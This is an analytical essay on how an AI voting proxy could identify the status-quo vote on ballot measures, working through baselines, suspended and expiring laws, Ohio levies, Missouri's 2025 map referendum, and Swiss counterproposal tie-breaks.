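A better test would take one new law and randomly ask half of a sample whether to approve it and the other half whether to reject it. If unsure people answered "no" to both questions, they would be favoring the word "no" itself. If they answered "no" to approving the law but "yes" to rejecting it, they would be favoring the status quo. Without evidence of the second pattern, a designer can't assume that a status-quo vote matches how unsure voters would vote on a question like Maine's, where the status-quo vote was "yes".

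### Official statements of what each vote does

Some states require officials to explain the effect of each answer, which is nearly what step 2 needs. Oregon has one of the more exacting rules. For a statewide measure, it requires one statement of up to 25 words on what happens if voters approve the measure and another on what happens if they reject it, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Initiative and Referendum* (2023). The two statements must use the same terms and parallel language as far as practicable, and the one about rejection must not mislead the average voter into thinking that approval would repeal an existing provision when it wouldn't. A voter who objects to the ballot title can ask the state's Supreme Court to review it.

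But Oregon requires these paired statements only for statewide measures. A local measure needs a neutral summary and a question of no more than 20 words, phrased so that a "yes" approves the measure. For local taxes, voters can also check the envelope, where officials must print in red whether it contains a vote on a proposed tax increase or on the renewal of a current tax. If the ballot has one of each, the envelope mentions only the increase.

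New York requires a statement of up to 30 words on what a "yes" or "no" vote means. The rule, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Readability laws for ballot measure language*, requires the statement to give the practical outcome "and not the legal mechanism". This suits a person in a voting booth, but a proxy needs the mechanism too, since a short account of practical outcomes could easily omit a detail like Arizona's lock-in.

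The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Make Ballot Questions Easier To Read and Understand*, passed in 2019, puts part of the attorney general's explanation under each question. That text describes what a "yes" favours and what a "no" opposes, but the reader must still work out what happens if "no" wins. According to Ballotpedia, the act also removed the rule that "yes" in a veto referendum must mean repeal. Ballotpedia still listed Maine in 2023 among the states where "yes" means repeal. Both can be true, since removing the requirement doesn't forbid the practice. But a proxy that can check the measure itself shouldn't rely on a stored list of what "yes" means in each state.

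Michigan's rule is looser. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* requires a "yes" vote to favour "the subject matter of the proposal or issue", but only to the extent that this won't confuse voters, and the question "need not be legally precise". In a veto referendum, the subject matter could be the new law or its rejection, so the same ambiguity arises as in South Dakota.

The Center for Civic Design, which studies how voters use ballots, wants a simpler rule under which "yes" always means change and "no" always means no change. This rule would have reversed what "yes" and "no" meant on Maine's 2018 question. It works less well for renewals, because the official who writes the question must first decide whether continuing a programme counts as change. The center's *Ballot questions are hard to understand* cites a 2014 measure in Fresno County, California, to renew a programme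 for clearing abandoned vehicles. The word "renewed" was the question's only hint that the programme already existed.

The same article describes a ballot that explained both answers but may still have confused people. Proposition 40 (2012) was a California referendum on state senate districts drawn by a citizens' commission. According to the ballot, "yes" approved the "new" districts and "no" rejected them. The Center thinks some voters took "yes" to mean a new way of drawing districts, when it kept the existing method. If "no" had won, officials supervised by the California Supreme Court would have adjusted the boundaries, not restored an earlier map. A proxy that always voted "no" to avoid change would therefore have voted to change the districts again.

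Where a state requires an official statement, the proxy should start with it, especially in Oregon, where voters can challenge the wording in court. It should then compare the statement with the text of the act, because a short summary can leave things out and its author may favor one side. The Center for Civic Design's second guide, *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence*, recommends explaining each option and offers a model sentence in which a vote against means "no changes to the current law". That wording is clear on most questions, but on the school sales tax it would mislead many voters even though it is true, because the tax ends next month under current law.

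## Repeals and challenged laws: finding which law is in force

The phrase "no changes to the current law" only helps a proxy that knows which law is current. On 3 November 2026, Missouri and Massachusetts each asked voters to approve a law that opponents had challenged by petition. The status-quo vote was "no" in Missouri, where the law had never taken effect, and "yes" in Massachusetts, where the law had been in force for two years.

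### What "keep the law" preserves

The simplest case is the repeal of a law that has operated for years. CBS News' *Massachusetts ballot question results* (2026) lists a question on reversing the state's 2016 legalisation of marijuana. Licensed shops have sold the drug since 2018, so keeping the law preserves what people are used to and is the status quo under all three baselines.

Washington voters also rejected Initiative 645, which would have repealed a tax on household income over $1 million, as Byrne (2026) reported for Ballotpedia. The legislature passed the tax in 2026 and set it to apply to income from 2028, so nobody had paid it by voting day, unlike the capital gains tax that Initiative 2109 targeted.

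Which vote counts as the status quo here depends on the baseline. No household was paying the tax yet, so under the current-policy baseline it was a "yes" to the repeal. It was a "no" under both current law and the baseline of what would happen if the initiative failed, because the law already set the tax to begin in 2028. If the reason for defaulting to the status quo is caution, that arguably favours the repeal, since nobody has lived with the tax yet. But the legislature had already decided to impose the tax, and a principal who asks for the status quo may not expect the proxy to help undo that decision.

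An initiative petition against an existing law leaves that law in force until the vote. A petition for a veto referendum usually suspends the law, typically before it has taken effect. In Missouri, as the state Supreme Court explained in *Maggard v. State of Missouri* (2026), most new laws take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, and opponents have the same 90 days to file their signatures. If enough signatures are valid, the law takes effect when a majority of voters approves it, "and not otherwise".

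Missouri's right-to-work law, which barred contracts that make workers pay union fees, never took effect. The secretary of state froze it in 2017 after opponents turned in signatures for a referendum, according to KBIA's *Missouri redistricting foes may have dealt big blow to Trump-backed congressional map* (2025), and voters defeated it the next year. If the ballot had used California's new labels, "Keep the law" would have been the vote for change, because the law was not in force.

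A veto referendum can also concern a law that is already in force, as in Massachusetts. Governor Maura Healey signed the state's gun law in July 2024. That October, while opponents were gathering signatures to suspend it, she declared it an emergency law, which put it into force at once. Under the state constitution, a petition can still send an emergency law to the voters, but it can't suspend the law in the meantime. By November 2026, most of the law's provisions had been in force for up to two years, depending on when each took effect. A proxy that treated every challenged law as suspended would have mistaken repeal for the status quo and voted for it.

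### Missouri's 2025 congressional map

Missouri's case was harder because officials and opponents disagreed for nine months about whether the law was in force. On 12 September 2025 the legislature passed House Bill 1 to replace the congressional districts adopted in 2022. President Trump had pressed Republican states to redraw their maps, and Missouri's new map divided Kansas City among three districts to unseat its Democratic congressman, Emanuel Cleaver. The map was due to take effect on 11 December.

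On 9 December, People Not Politicians delivered 691 boxes of petitions with more than 300,000 signatures. Its director, Richard von Glahn, said the new map was now suspended. The secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said it would not be suspended until he certified the referendum, and from 11 December he treated it as law. The group's lawyer pointed out that Hoskins's predecessor had suspended the right-to-work law as soon as the signatures came in.

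Two voters then asked the courts to declare the map suspended from the day the petition was filed. They lost in May 2026. The state's highest court reasoned that if filing alone could suspend a law, filing boxes of blank paper would suspend one. But the court also said it was "impossible to say" whether the map was in force until the signature check and any court challenge to it were over. If the petition proved valid, the map would turn out never to have taken effect. Nebraska's highest court took the same approach in 2019 to the law abolishing the death penalty.

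The Missouri Times reported that the May decision left the new map in effect. This fairly described what officials were doing, but a proxy that stored it as a statement of law would have recorded an answer the court had refused to give.

On 4 August, about 1.2 million people voted in a primary held on the 2025 map. Hoskins rejected the petition the same day, the last day the law allowed. He argued that the state and federal constitutions didn't allow a referendum on congressional districts, but didn't dispute the number of signatures. A trial judge agreed with him on 19 August.

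The state's highest court unanimously reversed that ruling on 3 September. It said House Bill 1 "is not the law and has never been the law", and the 2022 districts remained in force for November. The Pitch's *Missouri Supreme Court blocks gerrymandered congressional map, orders referendum vote* (2026) reports that the court also barred Hoskins from using the new map unless voters approved it. The court let the primary results stand, so candidates nominated in one set of districts ran in another.

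Missouri's attorney general asked the U.S. Supreme Court to pause the ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, acting alone, refused on 8 September. JURIST's *Supreme Court denies Missouri Republican's bid to use redrawn congressional map* (2026) notes that he gave no reason. That same day, a federal judge in St. Louis ordered the state to use the 2025 map after all. A federal appeals court declined to block that order on 9 September, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *People Not Politicians v. Onder* (2026) records that the justices blocked it the next day. They left the state ruling in place without deciding whether it was correct.

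On 3 November, Missourians rejected the 2025 congressional map (Proposition A) by 62% to 38% and elected their members of Congress in the 2022 districts, according to KBIA's *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A* (2026).

The table shows which map would have been the status quo on each date under each baseline. Reversion here means the districts that apply if voters reject the new law.

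| Date | Current policy | Current law | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025: legislature passes the new map | 2022 map | 2022 map | 2022 map, if opponents force a vote |
| 9 December 2025: opponents file signatures | 2022 map | 2022 map | 2022 map |
| 11 December 2025: officials treat the new map as law | 2025 map | Disputed | 2022 map |
| 12 May 2026: court rejects suspension on filing alone | 2025 map | Undecided | 2022 map |
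| 4 August 2026: primary; Hoskins rejects the petition | 2025 map | Disputed | 2022 map, if a court restores the vote |
| 3 September 2026: court rules the new map was never law | Unsettled, as officials seek to keep the 2025 map | 2022 map | 2022 map |
| 8 September 2026: Kavanaugh refuses a stay; federal judge orders the 2025 map | 2025 map, under the federal order | 2022 map under state law, with a federal challenge pending | 2022 map |
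| 10 September 2026: U.S. Supreme Court blocks that order | 2022 map | 2022 map | 2022 map |
| 3 November 2026: voters reject the new map | 2022 map | 2022 map | 2022 map |

The September ruling applied retroactively from December, so with hindsight the entry under current law is the 2022 map on every date. A proxy could not have known that in August. If it had used current policy as its baseline, it would have chosen "yes" when preparing its vote in August, but "no" by November.

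Even in August, current policy was less clear than it looks in the table, because both maps were in use. Missouri voters chose nominees in the 2025 districts in the primary, but their members of Congress still represented the 2022 districts that had elected them.

The lawyers argued over much the same question. In *Emergency Application for Stay and Administrative Stay Pending Appeal*, filed with the U.S. Supreme Court, Hanaway, Capozzi and colleagues (2026) called the 2025 map "duly enacted" and stressed how many people had already voted under it. Khanna, Chamblee-Ryan and colleagues (2026), representing von Glahn, replied in *Respondent's Opposition to Emergency Application for Stay and Administrative Stay Pending Appeal* that under Missouri law the map "never has been the status quo". They added that a stay, which only pauses a ruling, couldn't bring into force a map that had never been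 law. The state would need an injunction to do that, which is harder to get.

Both sides had a point, so a designer has to decide which one the proxy should follow. A current-policy baseline lets officials change the status quo by acting on a disputed law. Hoskins could have checked the petition by random sampling, which The Pitch reported would have given an answer before candidates filed for the primary. Instead he took until the last day, and by then the state had used the new map for an election.

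The legal baselines give petitioners a similar power. Hanaway and colleagues complain that about 3.3 percent of the state's voters can suspend a map passed by the legislature. A proxy that treats the old law as the status quo will then vote with those petitioners. Giving petitioners this power is easier to defend than letting officials set the baseline, because the state constitution provides for the suspension and someone checks the signatures. But it still lets a small group influence how the proxy votes for every unsure principal.

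The Missouri Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Measures* explains that a "no" vote on Proposition A leaves the 2022 boundaries in place, so the status quo was clear by voting day. The ballot question calls the 2022 plan "existing", but it also says the new boundaries "keep more counties intact". A proxy that searched for the word "keep" would therefore have mistaken the new boundaries for the status quo. One that searched for "Proposition A" might have found the wrong measure, because the 2018 vote on the right-to-work law had the same name.

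### What comes back when a law falls

House Bill 1 would have repealed Missouri's 2022 districts, but it never took effect, so the old map remained in force. It is harder to tell which law is in force when the challenged law has already taken effect and replaced an older one.

At common law, repealing a statute that had repealed an earlier one revived the earlier one. Many legislatures have reversed this rule, so the earlier law stays repealed unless they expressly revive it. A proxy therefore can't assume that a repeal restores the previous law. Some measures avoid the problem by providing a replacement, as Missouri's Amendment 3 did for the abortion-rights provision it would have repealed.

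Michigan had to settle which law was in force in 2012. A 1990 law let the state appoint a manager to run the finances of a city or school district in serious trouble. In March 2011 the legislature repealed it and passed a stronger version that also let managers change or cancel union contracts. Opponents gathered signatures for a veto referendum, and in August 2012, when the 2011 law had been in effect for about 17 months, officials suspended it until the November vote.

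It was then unclear which law governed the cities that already had managers. Under Michigan's anti-revival statute, repealing a law that repealed an earlier law doesn't bring back the earlier one. Opponents of the managers cited this statute to argue that neither law applied. Attorney General Bill Schuette disagreed in a formal opinion. He reasoned that suspending the 2011 law also suspended its clause repealing the 1990 law, and that the anti-revival statute covered repeals by the legislature, not rejection by voters. The state kept managers in place under the 1990 law.

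Voters rejected the 2011 law that November. A "no" therefore meant managers with fewer powers, although a voter could easily have taken it to mean no managers at all. If Schuette was right, "no" was the status-quo vote under all three baselines on voting day. Had the vote taken place in July, before the suspension, "yes" would have been the status-quo vote under the current-policy baseline. The outcome lasted only until December, when the legislature passed a new emergency-manager law. The new law included spending, which protected it from another veto referendum under Michigan's constitution.

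In Ireland in 1992, the status quo was a court ruling. A 1983 constitutional amendment had recognised an equal right to life of the unborn and the mother. In March 1992 the Supreme Court heard the case of a suicidal 14-year-old who was pregnant after a rape. The attorney general had tried to stop her from travelling to England for an abortion. In *Attorney General v. X*, the court held that abortion was lawful where there was a real and substantial risk to the mother's life, including a risk of suicide.

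The government responded by proposing a further amendment, which would have allowed abortion to save the mother's life but excluded the risk of suicide. Voters rejected it in November by almost two to one. Some thought it too strict and others too permissive. The ruling was now part of what the constitution meant, so the rejection didn't restore the position that most people had assumed before March. A proxy that read only the text of the 1983 amendment would have told its principal that a "no" kept the law as it was in 1983, omitting the ruling that prompted the vote.

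"No" was the status-quo vote under current law and reversion. Current policy is harder to apply here because parliament passed no law to put the ruling into practice until 2013. In the meantime, doctors still worked under a criminal statute from 1861, and women continued to travel to England. Neither a "yes" nor a "no" would have changed much of that straight away, so a proxy using current policy would have had little reason to prefer either.

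### Checks to make before voting

A proxy can find most of these problems with four checks, which it should make before it works out the effect of "yes" and "no".

1. Find the date on which the law starts, from the enacted text and any later order that changed it. If different provisions start on different dates, as in the Massachusetts gun law, record each one. This check would have shown that Washington's income tax hadn't begun.
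2. Find out whether a petition has suspended the law, and from what date. In Missouri and Nebraska the suspension dates from the filing of a petition that later proves valid, while Michigan suspended its 2011 law only after officials certified the petition. The proxy also needs to know whether the law had operated before that date.
3. Look for pending rulings on whether the law is in force or belongs on the ballot. The proxy should read the orders themselves and store its answer with a date, along with the answer it would give if the court ruled the other way. It should then check again immediately before voting. Missouri's last reversal came on 10 September, and federal law required the state to start sending ballots to overseas voters by 19 September. What officials say or do isn't enough to settle the matter, since Levitt (2026), in *von Glahn v. Hoskins*, records that the state's highest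 court held Hoskins in contempt for refusing to use the 2022 map, until he complied.
4. Work out what applies if the law falls. That might be an older law that never stopped applying, one that revives, a court ruling or no rule at all. The proxy should look for a repeal clause in the challenged law, the state's general rule on revival, and any opinion from its attorney general. It should then name the result in full. For Michigan, "the 1990 law, under which managers can't cancel union contracts" would have told a principal far more than "the emergency-manager law is rejected".

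## Expiring laws: when doing nothing changes the policy

An expiring law can pass all four checks and still leave the proxy without an answer. Nobody disputes that the school sales tax is in force or that it ends next month, but because of its sunset clause, keeping current policy requires a different vote from keeping current law.

On most ballot measures, a "no" vote means officials carry on as before, but if a measure to renew an expiring law fails, they stop enforcing that law once it expires. This applies to bans as well as taxes. If a city's five-year ban on holiday lets runs out and voters refuse to renew it, owners can start letting again, although nobody has passed a new rule.

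### One levy on three dates

Suppose a household pays $100 a year under a levy that runs until 31 December, and voters must decide whether to renew it at the same rate. The table gives the status-quo vote for three versions of the ballot.

| Date of the vote | If "yes" wins | If "no" wins | Current policy | Current law | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | The household goes on paying $100 a year | Payments end on 31 December | Yes | No | No |
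| January, with the tax restarting on 1 February | The household pays about $92 this year, then $100 a year | The household pays nothing | No | No | No |
| January, with the renewal back-dated to 1 January | The household pays $100 this year and each year after | The household pays nothing | No on the day of the vote; yes if the proxy compares whole years | No | No |

In November the levy is still in effect, so the baselines give different answers about whether renewing it is a new tax. By January it has lapsed, and the same renewal is a new tax under every baseline. Moving the vote by a few weeks therefore reverses the answer under current policy, even though the household would hardly notice the difference between $92 and $100.

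Back-dating makes this harder to defend. On voting day in January, nobody is collecting the levy, so a proxy that looks only at that day votes "no". But the household paid $100 last year and will pay $100 this year if "yes" wins, so a "no" result would change what it pays.

A designer could fix this with a look-back period, so that a policy still counts as current for some months after it lapses. Ohio has a similar rule for local taxes. Under *Section 5705.25* of the Ohio Revised Code, a levy remains an "existing levy" through the year after its last year on the tax list, and a local authority can ask voters to renew it at any election in that extra year. This suits Ohio's property tax because owners pay each year's tax in the following calendar year, so a household may still be paying the old levy when it votes on the renewal.

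The same section lets a renewal start a year early, in the old levy's final year. If voters reject such a renewal, the old levy still runs for that year. The proxy should list the reversion by date, because a "no" vote may change nothing at first and then let the tax expire a year later.

### California's tax on high incomes

Proposition 3 had a much longer gap between the vote and the expiry date. Campaigners and officials gave either 2030 or 2031 as the end of the tax, but both dates refer to the same event. Keller explains in *California voters passed Proposition 3, keeping top income tax rates* that the higher rates covered the 2030 tax year and would have lapsed in 2031.

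According to *Proposition 3* (2026), from California's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office, a "yes" vote would make permanent an income tax increase "in place since 2012", and a "no" vote would let it expire in 2031. A proxy can work out from this what each vote does, but not which baseline to use. In one passage, the office writes that the measure would "bring in" $5 billion to $15 billion a year, which compares it with a future without the tax increase. In its ballot summary, the office writes that the measure "maintains" the same sum, which compares it with today. A proxy that took its baseline from the verb would get a different answer depending on which passage it read.

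The tax applies to individuals who earn more than about $371,000 a year and couples who earn more than about $743,000. If the measure had failed, their rates of 10.3%, 11.3% and 12.3% would have dropped to 9.3% in 2031, according to Keller. Voters approved it by 59% to 41% in early returns, Jones reported in *Schools to Get Billions in Funding With Passage of Prop. 3*. The status-quo vote was "yes" if the baseline is current policy, and "no" if it is current law or reversion.

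The case for "yes" is weaker than it looks. Nobody's tax would have changed for more than four years after a "no", so supporters could have tried again in 2028 and 2030. A proxy that voted "yes" to prevent a sudden loss of school funding would have acted earlier than necessary.

Proposition 3 also changed an arrangement in place since 2012, under which the tax had an end date and came back to the voters. A "yes" vote made the tax permanent, and a "no" vote let it expire as scheduled. A principal who wanted another temporary extension, like the one in 2016, had no way to vote for it.

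### Renewal, replacement and new levies in Ohio

Ohio's local levies are a more frequent test of a proxy for the status quo, because school districts regularly ask voters to extend taxes that are about to end. The ballot text begins with "A renewal of a" for a plain renewal and "An additional tax" for a new levy. In both cases, voters choose "For the Tax Levy" or "Against the Tax Levy". Until 2026, Ohio also had replacement levies, which looked like renewals but usually raised taxes.

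According to *H.B. 28 Bill Analysis* (Bowerman, 2025), Ohio lowers the effective rate of most levies as property values rise, so that revenue doesn't grow with them. A renewal levy keeps the lowered rate, while a replacement levy went back to the original one.

Ohio states property tax rates in mills, and one mill is a dollar of tax on every $1,000 of taxable value. A 5-mill levy therefore costs a household $100 if its property has a taxable value of $20,000. If all property values then rise by a quarter, the household's taxable value becomes $25,000 and the effective rate falls to 4 mills, so the bill is still $100. A renewal at 4 mills keeps the bill at $100, but a replacement at 5 mills raises it to $125.

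The ballot for such a replacement didn't mention an increase, because the rate matched the one voters had originally approved. A proxy that compared the two rates would have found no change. But the ballot had to give the cost in dollars, so the proxy could have found the increase by comparing that figure with the household's last bill.

The effect of a "no" vote depended on whether the old levy had an end date. If it did, rejecting the replacement would let the tax end. A proxy choosing the option nearest to current policy would then vote "yes", since $125 is closer to $100 than zero is. But some levies run indefinitely, and under Section 5705.192 of the Ohio Revised Code, rejecting the replacement left such a levy in place. The status-quo vote was then "no" under all three baselines, even though the ballot used the word "replacement" in both cases.

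Signal Cleveland reports that Republican legislators argued voters easily confused replacements with renewals. Governor Mike DeWine vetoed their ban on replacements, but the legislature completed its override on 1 October 2025. The ban applies to elections from 1 January 2026, according to the Ohio Library Council. Ohio House Republicans wrote in *House, Senate Override Veto on Key Property Tax Reform* (2025) that school districts also lost the power to propose renewals that include an increase.

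The override also abolished school districts' "emergency" levies, which raised a fixed sum each year, and "substitute" levies, which grew with new construction. At first, districts risked being unable to renew emergency levies that were about to expire. Under a second law, in force since March 2026, a district can renew an old emergency or substitute levy as a "fixed-sum levy" for up to five years, at the same sum or less (Sorah, 2026, *H.B. 129 Final Analysis*). A proxy that looked for an earlier levy with the same name wouldn't find one, and might mistake the renewal for a new tax.

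Voters treat renewals and new levies very differently. The table uses long-run averages and March 2024 results from Axios' *Ohio school levies are falling flat* (2024) and a November 2025 count by the Ohio School Boards Association. The May 2026 figures come from WYSU's *District leaders digging into data after two-thirds of school levies fail* (2026), and the November 2026 figures come from VW Independent's *OSBA* (2026).

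| School levies in Ohio | Renewals that passed | New levies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 30 years to 2024 (operating levies) | 85% | 37% |
| March 2024 (operating levies) | 65% | 19% |
| November 2025 | 55 of 60 (92%) | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| May 2026 | 12 of 16 (75%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| November 2026 | 51 of 63 (81%) | 20 of 69 (29%) |

This is some evidence for the current-policy baseline. If most people voted "no" on taxes by default, renewals would fail about as often as new levies. But a renewal comes up only where voters approved the tax before, so those districts may be friendlier to school taxes. The figures also count levies rather than votes, and a few percentage points of extra support could turn many narrow defeats into narrow wins. And most of these voters may have had a firm opinion, so we can learn little from the figures about the unsure voters whom a default rule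 is meant to copy.

A renewal can still fail. In November 2026, voters in the small Bethel-Tate district rejected the renewal of a fixed-sum levy they had last approved in 2021, according to WVXU's *Which local school levies passed and failed* (2026). The levy raised about $1.51 million a year and cost $192 per $100,000 of home value. The district had already cut staff and reduced busing to the state minimum.

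WVXU also describes a vote in the Lakota district, where voters approved a $223 million bond to rebuild schools. Its 2.20-mill tax starts in 2029, after a 2.23-mill tax for an older bond ends. A "yes" vote therefore meant almost no change to a household's tax bill, but it committed the district to 37 years of new debt and a large building programme. "Current policy" could refer to the tax bill or to what the district does, so a designer has to decide which the proxy should hold constant. For a principal who has expressed no view, the new debt seems a good reason not to treat "yes" as the cautious vote.

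### What the choice of baseline was worth in Congress

In 2025 the US Congress had a similar argument about tax cuts it had passed in 2017, many of which were about to expire. Republicans wanted to make them permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The dispute was over whether to measure the bill's cost against current law or current policy. This was not a ballot question, but the difference between the two could be stated in dollars.

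The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, projected that the final act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law, under which the cuts would end. Compared with current policy, under which the cuts would continue, the act would reduce deficits by $366 billion, as the Washington Examiner reported in *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

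Each figure is a subtraction. If $D$ stands for total deficits over the decade, the cost of a bill against a given baseline is

$$C_{\text{baseline}} = D_{\text{bill}} - D_{\text{baseline}}$$

and the gap between the two estimates is

$$C_{\text{law}} - C_{\text{policy}} = D_{\text{policy}} - D_{\text{law}}$$

The bill cancels out of the second line, so the gap of about $3.8 trillion depends only on whether the baseline includes the expiring cuts. For an earlier Senate version, Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives a cost of nearly $3.3 trillion if the baseline leaves out the expiring cuts and a saving of $507.6 billion if it includes them. Both figures differ from those for the final act, but the gap is again about $3.8 trillion.

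Supporters of the current-policy figure could point out that keeping a tax rate the same doesn't feel like a tax cut to taxpayers. But the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, in *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, called current law the "more appropriate" baseline. Without the bill, the Treasury would have collected more in taxes, so passing the bill meant borrowing more.

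Who set each baseline also mattered. In a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, the Congressional Budget Office explained that a 1985 statute governs how it builds its usual baseline. The other baseline included adjustments by the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, whose party was trying to pass the bill. The designer of a voting proxy could also be tempted to choose a baseline that favors one side, and so should fix the baseline before anyone knows which measures will come up.

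The proxy should also keep the same baseline from one vote to the next. In 2017, Congress counted the cost of the temporary tax cuts only up to their end date. If it then treats an extension as free because the cuts already exist, no estimate includes the cost of the later years. A Californian could switch baselines in the same way by approving the income tax in 2012 because it was temporary, and its extension in 2026 because it was already in place.

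### "Continuing" a plant that had closed

On 23 August 2025, Taiwan held a referendum on the Maanshan nuclear plant whose wording suggested a renewal, but the policy had already ended. The plant's last working reactor went offline on 17 May, when its 40-year licence expired. Legislators approved the referendum a few days later, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*.

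Voters had to say whether the plant should "continue operating" once the authorities had confirmed that it was safe. World Nuclear News' *Date set for Taiwan referendum on nuclear restart* reports that Taiwan's election commission approved this wording while acknowledging that the plant had "stopped operating". Reuters' *Taiwan nuclear plant re-opening vote fails as approval threshold missed* (2025) described the same question as being about re-opening the plant.

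About 4.34 million people voted "yes" and 1.51 million voted "no", but the proposal failed. It needed "yes" votes from at least a quarter of all eligible voters, or 5,000,523 people (Focus Taiwan, 2025). Turnout was 29.53 percent, so enough people voted to reach that threshold, but the "yes" votes fell about 660,000 short.

On the day of the vote, the plant was shut, its licence had expired and a failed referendum would leave it shut, so "no" was the status-quo vote under all three baselines. Before 17 May, "yes" would have been the status-quo vote under the current-policy baseline. A proxy that relied on the word "continue" would have wrongly classified "yes" as the status-quo vote in August.

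A proxy with a one-year look-back would have treated a plant closed for three months as still running. Ohio's extra year works because a renewed tax can start when the old one ends, whereas a reactor needs safety checks before it can restart. A look-back should therefore apply only where a "yes" vote would restore the policy without a real interruption.

The threshold also affects how much a status-quo vote matters. In Taiwan, the proposal would have failed even if nobody had voted "no", so a proxy could have left the question blank and protected the status quo just as well without using its principal's vote. "No" votes would matter more if "yes" came close to 5 million, because they could then decide which side had more votes.

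### Whether the end date was part of the deal

People who favour renewal argue that the status quo is whatever the public already lives with. In California, the California Budget & Policy Center stressed that Proposition 3 "would not raise taxes or create new tax rates". Paviour (2026) reports in *Amid 'Billionaire' Tax Battles, California 'Millionaire' Tax Extension Faces Few Foes* that supporters also argued that long-term education spending had come to depend on the money. The president of the state's largest teachers' union warned that one in six educators could lose their jobs while the wealthiest got a tax break. The one-in-six figure is a campaigner's estimate, but the warning fits the cautious motive for a status-quo default.

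A weakness of this argument is that the end date was public from the start. A state that pays for permanent jobs with temporary money takes a risk, and it seems odd for that to strengthen its claim to the money. Still, the teachers and pupils who would bear the loss didn't make that decision.

Opponents of renewal appeal to the original promise, as when a commentary in CalMatters (2026) objected to extending tax increases that "voters were repeatedly told would expire". Some people presumably voted for the 2012 tax only because it was temporary. If proxies treat its expiry as the change, the votes they cast for people who have expressed no view help remove the condition on which others supported the tax. A default "yes" also relieves the law's supporters of the burden of winning again, which a sunset clause places on them.

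But a promise that a law will end unless voters renew it leaves them free to renew it. Californians had already changed the terms in 2016, and nothing in the original deal stopped them from doing so again. The objection is therefore much stronger against a proxy that votes "yes" by default than against voters who have thought about it and want to keep the tax.

Which vote counts as the status quo depends largely on why the law had an end date. According to the text of Proposition 3 in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the 2012 tax was meant to "stave off extreme cuts to public education", which supports the view that it was an emergency measure. Ohio law provides a standard ballot form for renewals and an extra year in which to hold the vote, so an end date there looks more like a regular review than a plan to stop collecting the tax. A "yes" is therefore easier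 to justify as the status-quo vote on a routine Ohio renewal than on a measure that makes an emergency tax permanent.

A proxy could look for this evidence in the original law and the official arguments for it. Often it won't find a clear reason for the expiration date, because some legislators wanted a review, others wanted the law to end, and the date was all they could agree on. The principal's instructions then matter more.

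The setup question suggested earlier is about a service that will end unless voters renew it, which probably encourages people to keep the service. A designer could add a second question: "If a temporary tax will end unless voters renew it, should I vote to renew it, vote to let it end, or leave the question blank?" On a school levy, both questions are about the same vote. If someone wants to keep the service but let the tax end, the proxy should show them an example of such a levy and ask again.

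## Ballots with more than two options

California's Proposition 3 offered only "yes" and "no", but some ballots offer three or more outcomes. A default rule written for yes-or-no questions can fail on these ballots even when everyone agrees what the status quo is, because there may be no single vote that corresponds to it. The table shows five places where the status quo can be.

| Where the status quo is | Example | What "vote for the status quo" means there |
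|---|---|---|
| One of the listed options | New Zealand's second flag vote, 2016 | Choose the existing flag |
| Implied by a "no" to every proposal | Switzerland's cash vote, 2026 | Vote "no" twice, with no guidance on the tie-break |
| Split over several options | Puerto Rico, 1998 | Two options each have a claim |
| Described in a form that doesn't yet exist | Puerto Rico, 1993 | Choose the nearest option, which includes some changes |
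| Missing | Puerto Rico, 2024 | No vote qualifies |

### The Swiss tie-break

In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures are enough to put a constitutional amendment to a national vote. Parliament can respond with its own amendment on the same subject, called a counterproposal, and voters decide on both on the same day. On 8 March 2026, they voted on an initiative called "Cash is freedom" and a counterproposal to it.

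Swiss law already required the national bank to guarantee the supply of cash and made the franc the national currency. Under the initiative, the constitution would require the federal government to keep enough coins or banknotes available, and would require a national vote before another currency could replace the franc. The counterproposal moved the existing legal provisions into the constitution almost word for word.

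The ballot had three questions, as Kanton Uri's *Stimmzettel für die Volksabstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026) shows. People voted yes or no on the initiative, yes or no on the counterproposal, and then chose in a tie-break which of the two should take effect if both passed. According to the official booklet, Bundeskanzlei's *Volksabstimmung 8. März 2026* (2025), people could answer the tie-break even if they had voted no on both.

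An amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the states of the Swiss federation. If voters prefer one text on the tie-break but most cantons prefer the other, officials add each text's percentage of the vote to its percentage of the cantons, and the text with the higher sum takes effect, according to admin.ch's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal* (2026).

The tie-break didn't matter this time because only the counterproposal passed. It won 73.4 percent of the vote and every canton, while 54.4 percent voted against the initiative, according to gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026). Voters also preferred the counterproposal on the tie-break, by about 63 to 37 percent, according to Šedová's *Swiss reject “cash initiative” but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply* (2026).

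A proxy with current law as its baseline would have voted no on both texts, since either one would change the constitution. Current policy was a less useful baseline, because the booklet said that neither text would have any practical effect. Someone who likes things as they are might even have wanted a yes to make the current rules on cash more likely to last, since either amendment would stop parliament from changing them without a vote of the people and the cantons.

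Neither answer to the tie-break is a vote for the status quo, because the question applies only if both reforms have passed. A proxy whose only default is the status quo therefore has to leave the tie-break blank.

### How two no votes can swap one reform for another

Suppose 900 people vote directly on an initiative and a counterproposal, and 100 AI proxies then add their default votes of no, no and blank. This example leaves out the cantons to keep the sums simple.

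| | 900 direct voters | With 100 proxies added |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | 480 yes, 420 no | 480 yes, 520 no |
| Counterproposal | 560 yes, 340 no | 560 yes, 440 no |
| Tie-break | 500 for the initiative, 400 for the counterproposal | The same, but no longer relevant |
| What takes effect | The initiative | The counterproposal |

Without the proxies, both texts pass and the initiative wins the tie-break, but counting them makes the initiative fail, so the counterproposal takes effect. The default therefore changes which reform replaces the status quo, overriding the preference that direct voters expressed on the tie-break.

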